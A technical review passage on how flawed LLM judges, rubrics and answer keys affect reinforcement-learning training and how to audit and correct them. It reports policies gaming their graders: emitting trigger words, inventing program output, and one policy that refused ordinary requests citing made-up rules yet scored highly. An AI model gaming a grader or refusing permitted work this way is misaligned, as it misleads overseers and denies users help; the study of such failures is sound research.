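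The two keywords had such different effects because the policy learned the behaviour that went with each word. With "Certainly", it opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a program and then made up the program's output, because it could not run code. An answer containing the keyword always earned a reward, while any other answer earned one only if it was right, which was rare at first.

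### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that output $i$ would get from a perfect judge. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −1/3.

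To test this measure, the researchers sampled 10,240 outputs from OLMo before training and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a judge that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. These four examples show the typical outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
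|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct working, and accuracy levelled off too early. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared if they were rare and otherwise came to dominate the outputs. The policy rewarded for the phrase "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

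This is a serious problem for any audit that relies on J alone. At the start, the judge with the "reason step by" error accepted every right answer and about 13–15% of wrong ones, so its J was roughly 0.86. The judge that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, yet OLMo reached 87% accuracy with it.

Conditional advantage and frequency don't always predict the outcome. A rare trigger with bad effects doesn't always die out, since the "python" run that collapsed had a very low false positive rate at first. Egashira and colleagues chose three-word phrases partly because single words followed the pattern less consistently.

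How much harm an error does also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained as an assistant, never wrote "python" during training, so that error did no harm. But accepting nearly right answers usually made this model worse, while the two base models only leveled off. Auditing a judge with one policy may therefore miss an error that another policy would exploit.

Making the trigger unreliable reduced the harm. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it. Honest attempts probably soon earned more than the trick. Teams that call a judge repeatedly to reduce noise can make a trick more reliable if they take a majority vote. If a judge accepts a trick 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 independent calls accepts it 75% of the time, while the average of the 11 verdicts stays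 near 0.6. Averaging is therefore safer than voting when a trick works more than half the time.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect comparison with a reference answer gives bad rewards if the reference is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. An earlier experiment with the same data had found that training on wrong labels worked nearly as well as training on right ones. But at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, for instance because a problem had several valid answers.

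After removing these, Zhu and Kang found that accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with clean labels. The average drop across several benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. Other variants of the training algorithm, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, didn't restore the lost accuracy.

When every label is wrong, no right answer earns a reward, so J can't be positive. The policy trained on these labels still did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when they had several. The improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format. A reward for the format alone worked at least as well.

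The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because it could repeat mistakes it already tended to make. A judge built from the same model as the policy might create a similar problem if it accepts the mistakes that both tend to make.

Human mistakes in the training data also lower models' scores. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with database queries as answers, and corrected 372 of them. Five large models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

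### Leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a real set of programming tests. The benchmark MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version adds about 100 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, with rewards from either the original tests or the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for the main comparison.

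After 400 steps, the policy trained on the original, leaky tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward than the other policy but scored 0.20 points lower on new problems. The upper confidence bound for the latter difference was 0.75 points. Both policies had improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP problems, so the leaky tests could have reduced the improvement by a quarter.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout, and it did not grow in a longer run of 800 steps. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or other technical problems.

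The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training doesn't seem to have taught it new ways to exploit the tests. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually won't pass them for the next, whereas "Certainly" earns a reward everywhere. The models were small and the runs were short, so a stronger policy might still find an exploit that works on many problems.

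A small audit before training predicted which problems would have higher shares of undeserved rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of undeserved rewards during training was 0.80. A team could audit a judge the same way by sampling outputs from its own policy before training and having a trusted checker examine the ones the judge accepts.

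### Why random rewards can raise scores

A higher benchmark score after training on a judge's rewards is weak evidence that the judge is reliable. In a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, as Gupta and Joshi report. On this benchmark, a useless judge could have looked almost as good as a perfect one. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

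The newsletter post Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* placed the result among several papers that made it unclear what this kind of training contributes. Researchers still disagree about the explanation:

- **Clipping.** Training algorithms limit how much each update can change an output's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which helps it solve these problems.
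- **Memorised answers.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.
- **Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the effect of clipping too small to act as a learning signal, and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. Its explanation is that stronger models benefit more.

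A newer experiment makes it harder to attribute the effect to one model family or to memorised training questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. A version of OLMo 2 still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems, provided the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training must have brought out an ability the models already had, since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from.

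A rising score therefore means little without a comparison. Gupta and Joshi recommend running controls with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, testing more than one model family, and using benchmarks newer than the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a random-reward control would have shown that correct rewards raised the score 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

### From sums to open-ended tasks

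The experiments above fit Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Gupta and Joshi also say that errors the policy can't exploit do gradual or limited damage, and they count Zhu and Kang's wrong labels among these errors. That classification is doubtful, because the policy earned far more reward from the wrong labels than from the right ones.

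The survey's evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. An exploitable error is also easier to recognise after a policy has exploited it.

Conditional advantage might help find such errors in advance, but measuring it in fiction or medical advice would require many human labels. Suppose experts label 400 outputs and 12.8% of them contain a suspicious trait. That leaves about 51 outputs for estimating the trait's conditional advantage, with a standard error of roughly 0.14. An effect of −0.13, like that of "reason step by", would be indistinguishable from zero. Egashira and colleagues could detect it because a program checked all 10,240 outputs.

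The experiments also make it unusually easy to tell a good answer from a trick, because a sum is either right or wrong. A confident tone or a vivid metaphor may improve some stories and spoil others, so its conditional advantage could differ between prompts and readers. Succeeding without tricks may also be rarer on difficult open-ended tasks, which would make training more likely to favor them.

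A few experiments use tasks closer to open-ended work. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on requests for help in many subjects, using reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies. The win rate of the policy trained with the 85% model exceeded its loss rate by only 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% model, but by about 25 points against the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model's scores also varied much less, so its lower accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

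Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey planted eight biases in judges that graded with rubrics. Policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. A trial run of 50 steps would have ended before policies exploited any of the biases.

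## Training runs with real judges, scored by a better one

An audit is worth doing only if it predicts what training on the judge will produce. The experiments with planted errors can't show whether it does, because real judges may make different mistakes and no program can check the results of open-ended tasks. Researchers therefore train a policy with one judge and score its outputs with a second that they consider better, such as a larger model or a panel of models. If the first judge's scores rise and the second's don't, the policy has probably learned to exploit the first judge's errors, which is called reward hacking.

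The weak point of this design is the evaluator. If it shares the training judge's mistakes, both scores rise together and a failed run looks like a success. People could serve as evaluators, but nearly all the results below use language models instead.

### Accuracy before training and results afterwards

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct. At least two people labelled each answer, and the verifier sees a reference answer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a different verifier in each of five runs. Because half the answers are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one:

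| Verifier | Accuracy on all answers | J | Accuracy on numbers and expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| math-verify (a program) | 67.0% | 0.34 | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 95.8% |

The two most accurate verifiers produced clear gains on mathematics benchmarks. Yan and colleagues report that weaker verifiers may make the policy worse. However, they used only one policy and published curves rather than final scores.

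A decline would be hard to explain with the simplest theory, since all five verifiers have a positive J, which should slow learning but not reverse it. It would mean that either the weak verifiers' mistakes were not random or their J was much lower on this policy's answers than on the benchmark.

The average is a poor guide even here. The program math-verify does poorly on multiple-choice and text answers, but the last column shows that on numbers and expressions it is almost as accurate as Qwen3-1.7B. That column is more useful than the average for a team training only on mathematics.

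A harder test set isn't necessarily a better predictor. On a second set, built from answers that models disagreed about, math-verify scored 76.0% and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%. But 70.9% of the answers in that set are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored nearly as well as Qwen3-4B.

In medicine and science, Zhang and colleagues found a weaker link between a judge's accuracy and the results of training with it. They trained two small policies with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on two test sets per domain. Policies trained on ratings from 0 to 10 beat those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence that ratings are better, since 16 fair coin flips would give at least 10 heads 23% of the time.

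With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, however, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that judge less accurate in all four settings. The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. The gains were small, at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other changes to the judge's instructions moved its accuracy and the quality of the trained policy in the same direction. Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. Grading every criterion in a single call made the smaller judge more lenient, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

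Replacing the small judge with GPT-OSS-20B, while keeping true-or-false verdicts, raised the final score in seven of eight comparisons. For one of the two policies, Qwen3-1.7B, the change never exceeded 0.008. This modest benefit may be partly an artefact, because the final grader belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and was also one of the three models whose majority vote supplied the gold labels for accuracy.

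### Similar agreement, opposite results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying case. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and had it score about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training policies on general requests for up to 1,200 steps.

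Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 outputs from other models. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
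| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

The agreement scores don't distinguish the successful training runs from the failed ones. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the 4B judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning did not seem to. That 4B judge's agreement score was less than a point away from that of the 4B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

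The policies that appeared to succeed had also failed. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the most successful, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. In every output, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule against it, and then assured the reader that refusing was correct. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and still did after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick.

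A second evaluator made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each output with one from another model, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The benchmark uses a different judge, different prompts and comparisons instead of scores, so none of those changes guarantees an independent check. (Many judges can be won over by text that has little to do with the task, and a policy may discover such text by chance.)

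This changes the meaning of the agreement scores, because copying the gold judge's reasoning probably made the small judges better at reproducing its mistakes as well as its sound verdicts. A policy trained against a small judge could then learn to exploit the gold judge. The experiment therefore can't show that reasoning judges are safer to train on, but it does show that people need to read some of the outputs the evaluator scores highest. In this case, reading a handful would have been enough.

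The gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A team that sees such a jump should read the outputs before treating it as an improvement.

### Wrong credits during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a judge's mistakes through training more closely than the other studies here. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with two runs in each domain, one judged by GPT-4o-mini and the other by the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Only the judge and the domain's prompts differed between runs. Every 25 steps, the training judge and a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the policy's outputs on 300 test prompts.

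Their main measure looks only at what the policy has just learned to get credit for. It is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $U_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say it isn't met. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, $E_t$ is 40%. The measure is conservative because credit doesn't count as wrong when the panel is divided.

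It is possible to compare these results with an audit before training. Converting the published error figures to J requires the share of criteria that the untrained policy really met. The panel's scores suggest about 30%, which gives these rough figures:

| Domain and judge | Agreement before training | J | Wrong share of all credits before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
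| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 0.63 | 31% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 0.57 | 44% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 0.82 | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 0.84 | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The early audit ranked the judges correctly. For GPT-OSS-120B, it also gave a close estimate of the share of wrong credits throughout training. For GPT-4o-mini, it greatly underestimated that share, and a team could not have predicted from a J of 0.63 that two thirds of the new credits would eventually be wrong.

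A rising $E_t$ doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was making more mistakes. For example, a policy might first gain 61 correct credits and 39 wrong ones, and later, with fewer real improvements left to make, gain 21 correct and 39 wrong. The wrong share rises from 39% to 65%, although the number of wrong credits gained is the same both times. In training, wrong credits still accumulated, and GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off.

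The policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, also lost some real ability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and GPT-4.1 as the grader, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this decline as a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. By this benchmark, training on the weak judge was still better than not training, but stopping earlier would have been better.

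Using a larger policy didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the wrong share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the similar rise at all three sizes is the best available evidence that the pattern isn't a fluke.

GPT-5.4 then described why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as listing two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something that the output only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these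 errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were similar for both judges, in both domains and throughout training.

That stability is useful for auditors. They can't see the policy's future outputs, but they can test for these three errors in advance. For instance, they can delete one of three required symptoms from an answer and check whether the judge withdraws the credit.

The panel isn't clearly better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which limits what the experiment can show about that judge. The researchers measured each model's agreement with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each domain, averaging the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B's error rate may be low and steady partly because it shares mistakes with the panel.

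### A strong judge with a faulty rubric

To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged the answers with the rubric and without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (Counts that leave out ties give about 82%.)

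The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 27.6%, but its score on criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. One would expect this from rubrics that put 90.2% of their weight on inclusion.

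Judge errors made the problem worse. When GPT-5.4 graded without a rubric, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 for the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Training with the better judge avoided much of the loss, and the rest probably came from the rubrics.

It is less certain that the trained answers were worse for a patient. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and they defined factual correctness by the number of false claims. These instructions weren't neutral about length, because a longer answer can contain more false claims without having a higher error rate. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect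 claims, but the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong.

The same policy's scores on the physicians' HealthBench rubrics rose throughout most of training, which suggests the opposite. But 76% of the weight in those rubrics also rewards inclusion, so they may have the same flaw. Only readers with medical knowledge who compare whole answers without either set of instructions could resolve the question.

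*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separated rubric errors from judge errors by keeping the judge fixed and changing the rubric. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, model-written rubrics let an answer with unsupported claims match or beat an honest one in 36% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. This never happened with rubrics based on a checked account of what the evidence allowed. The measured rate also depended on the evaluator. For one model's rubrics, it varied between 33% and 76% when only the final checker's set-up changed.

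A team can tell the two faults apart during training by having experts review the same outputs with and without the rubric. If the experts agree with the credit the judge gave under the rubric but still prefer the original model's answers when reviewing without it, the rubric is at fault.

### Why the map goes out of date

The mistakes that GPT-4o-mini rewarded mattered more as the policy learned. A judge's error rates can also change because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each model then judged all the others' solutions without a reference answer.

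The true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, or one minus the FPR. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, this rate was 0.68 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so the FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Since the TPR can't exceed 1, J was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions. An audit on the weaker model's solutions would have made the judge look far better.

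The TPR was high for nearly all pairs of models and rose slightly with the solver's ability, so judges mostly became more lenient. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes solvers make. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the fall. When a strong model rarely fails, a larger share of its supposed failures may be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty key, and a judge is right to accept those. The experiment also compares different models rather than following one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how far a fixed audit underestimates exploitable errors in reinforcement learning, though they cite one reward model, used to score reasoning steps, that became less accurate as training went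 on.

A change in the mix of prompts can also make an audit obsolete. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same data from Zhou and colleagues, judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Training pipelines often drop prompts that the policy has mastered, which would lower the judge's TPR even if the judge and the policy's style stayed the same.

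The policy may also become more likely to exploit an error as training continues. In the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI described earlier, later versions of a model sided with their grader more often. The researchers had taught the models what the grader rewarded, so the result doesn't show that a policy will discover a judge's errors by itself. But it suggests that an error an early version doesn't exploit may still cause harm later.

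### When to repeat the audit

A judge's acceptance rate can show that an audit is out of date without any new labels. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it can't accept a larger share of outputs than its TPR, even if every output is good. The medical judge in the introduction had a TPR of 0.80, so if it starts accepting 90% of the policy's outputs, its error rates must have changed. (With 100 good outputs in the original audit, the TPR has a margin of error of about 0.08, so an acceptance rate of 82% wouldn't be enough to show a change.) The change could be harmless, for instance if good answers have become easier to recognise, but the audit still needs new labels.

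Below that ceiling, a team can check the old error rates by labeling a few outputs. Suppose the medical judge accepts 75% of outputs. With the original error rates, the acceptance-rate formula given earlier estimates the share of good outputs as (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.40, or 87.5%. Experts label 50 new outputs and find that only 60% are good. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, including the uncertainty in the original audit of 200 outputs, so the audit is probably out of date. The team should measure the TPR and FPR again with a full sample.

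How often to look depends on how fast an exploitable error can spread. In the simple growth model from the theory section, the odds that an output contains a trick grow by a constant factor $e^g$ per step while the trick's advantage stays the same. The number of steps needed to go from a share $a$ of outputs to a share $b$ is then

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{b\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-b)}$$

A sample of 100 outputs has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a trick that appears in 3% of outputs. To catch the trick before it reaches 20%, the team needs to take such a sample at least once while the trick grows from 3% to 20%. That growth takes 27 steps if the trick rises from 0.5% to half of all outputs in 68 steps, and 189 steps if that rise takes 478. The 68 and 478 steps are the shortest and longest times that policies needed to exploit planted biases in the study of rubric judges described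 earlier, although that study didn't measure the shares assumed here.

An interval of about 25 steps is therefore sensible at the start of a run, and it is close to what researchers already use. Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check every 20 steps on prompts unlike those used in training. In that check, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade each output. The paper tracks the "overclaim fraction", which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects, as well as the gap between the two judges' scores.

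Having people do every check would be too expensive. A 475-step run would need 19 checks, each with 100 labels in each of 20 domains, for a total of 38,000 labels. A stronger judge can do the routine checks, with people stepping in when the gap widens. If the gap widens, it is better to check a larger sample than to stop the run immediately, because 19 independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm.

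A cheaper warning sign comes from the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how probable those answers are, per word fragment, when it can't see the rubric and when it can:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log p(o \mid x) - \log p(o \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $o$ is an answer written with the rubric. $\Delta$ is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, $\Delta$ stopped rising or fell back around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of the run. With the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept rising until the end.

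This signal doesn't require a second judge or new labels, so a team could compute it in every domain and first audit the domains where it has stalled. But it measures quality by the rubric, so it would not have detected the longer, less relevant answers that the rubric encouraged.

Another easy test is to paraphrase the outputs and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were reworded, which suggests that much of the gain came from phrasing.

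A new version of the judge, revised rubrics, a different mix of prompts, or a sudden jump in either judge's score should trigger a new audit, even if none is scheduled. The new sample has to come from the current policy and should include outputs that both judges rate highly. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gap between the judges would have looked reassuring, and only people reading the best-rated answers could see that the policy was refusing to answer.

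## Trials of gating, reweighting and asking a stronger judge

A team whose audit finds a weak judge can correct the rewards for the judge's known error rates, shrink the doubtful rewards, ask a stronger judge about some outputs, or pay people for labels. Researchers have tried most of these remedies in training, usually on small models and often with one run per setting, so a gain of a point or two is weak evidence that a remedy works.

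### Correcting for known error rates

If the judge gives a reward $r$ of 1 to outputs it accepts and 0 to the rest, good outputs earn the TPR on average and bad ones earn the FPR. With $g=1$ for a good output and $g=0$ for a bad one, the average reward is

$$E[r \mid g] = \text{FPR} + J g$$

Solving for $g$ gives a corrected reward that is right on average:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

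The introduction's medical judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40, so an accepted answer gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −1. Good answers then average 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1, and bad ones average 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.

The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{r} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{J^2} \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{r} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2}$$

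These variances are 1.0 and 1.5 for the medical judge. They are about 9.4 and 9.6 for a judge with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.44, which give a J of 0.16. The formula is undefined when J is zero. If noise in a small audit made a slightly positive J look negative, the correction would reverse the judge's preferences.

Correcting the rewards before GRPO normalises them has no effect, because the correction only shifts and rescales them and the normalisation removes both changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways round this. One is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. This estimate is the square root of the corrected rewards' variance minus the variance added by the judge's mistakes. For the medical judge, on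 a prompt where half the answers are good, the subtraction gives 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, which is the variance of error-free yes-or-no rewards.

They measured each judge's error rates on 20% of the training problems, using correct answers and copies that they had corrupted by changing numbers or adding bugs. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (APPS):

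| Task and judge | J | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

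The correction also helped in all 16 Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial errors, though it often recovered only part of the loss. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on harder mathematics problems from 24.9% to 31.6%, while clean rewards gave 52.2%.

The gains are consistent in direction, but their size is uncertain. In a test with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also applied the correction without adjusting the normalisation, which in theory changes nothing. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one judge and rose by 0.8 with the other. This probably shows how much two equivalent runs can differ, although the researchers take it as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary. The full method gained only 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same test.

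Another reason for doubt is that the experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO the corrected advantages are simply the old ones divided by J. That resembles training with larger updates or a weaker KL penalty, which a team could try without any audit. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the usual clipping raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points in a short test, so the original set-up may have exaggerated the harm from noise.

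If the correction used separate error rates for each domain, it would multiply advantages by 1.2 in code explanation, 2.5 in medicine and 6 in a domain with a J of 0.16. The noisiest domain would gain the most influence, although reweighting is meant to reduce its influence.

A variant by Cai and colleagues (2025) needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects good outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the team estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule rejects to a small judge. When the rule wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule alone was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

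Both methods assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is good. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys violate this assumption, and Cai and colleagues' variant failed on them even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method on an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Shrinking uncertain rewards

Reweighting can use the judge's uncertainty about each output instead of one error rate for the whole domain. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores for each output. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that about 90% of the true scores fall inside, then convert the width of output $i$'s range into a noise variance $n_i^2$. The new advantage is

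$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the group's mean reward, and $s^2$ is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. If the judge is equally unsure about every output and noise makes up three quarters of the variance, all the advantages are half as large as under GRPO. A group whose scores are pure guesswork has almost no influence.

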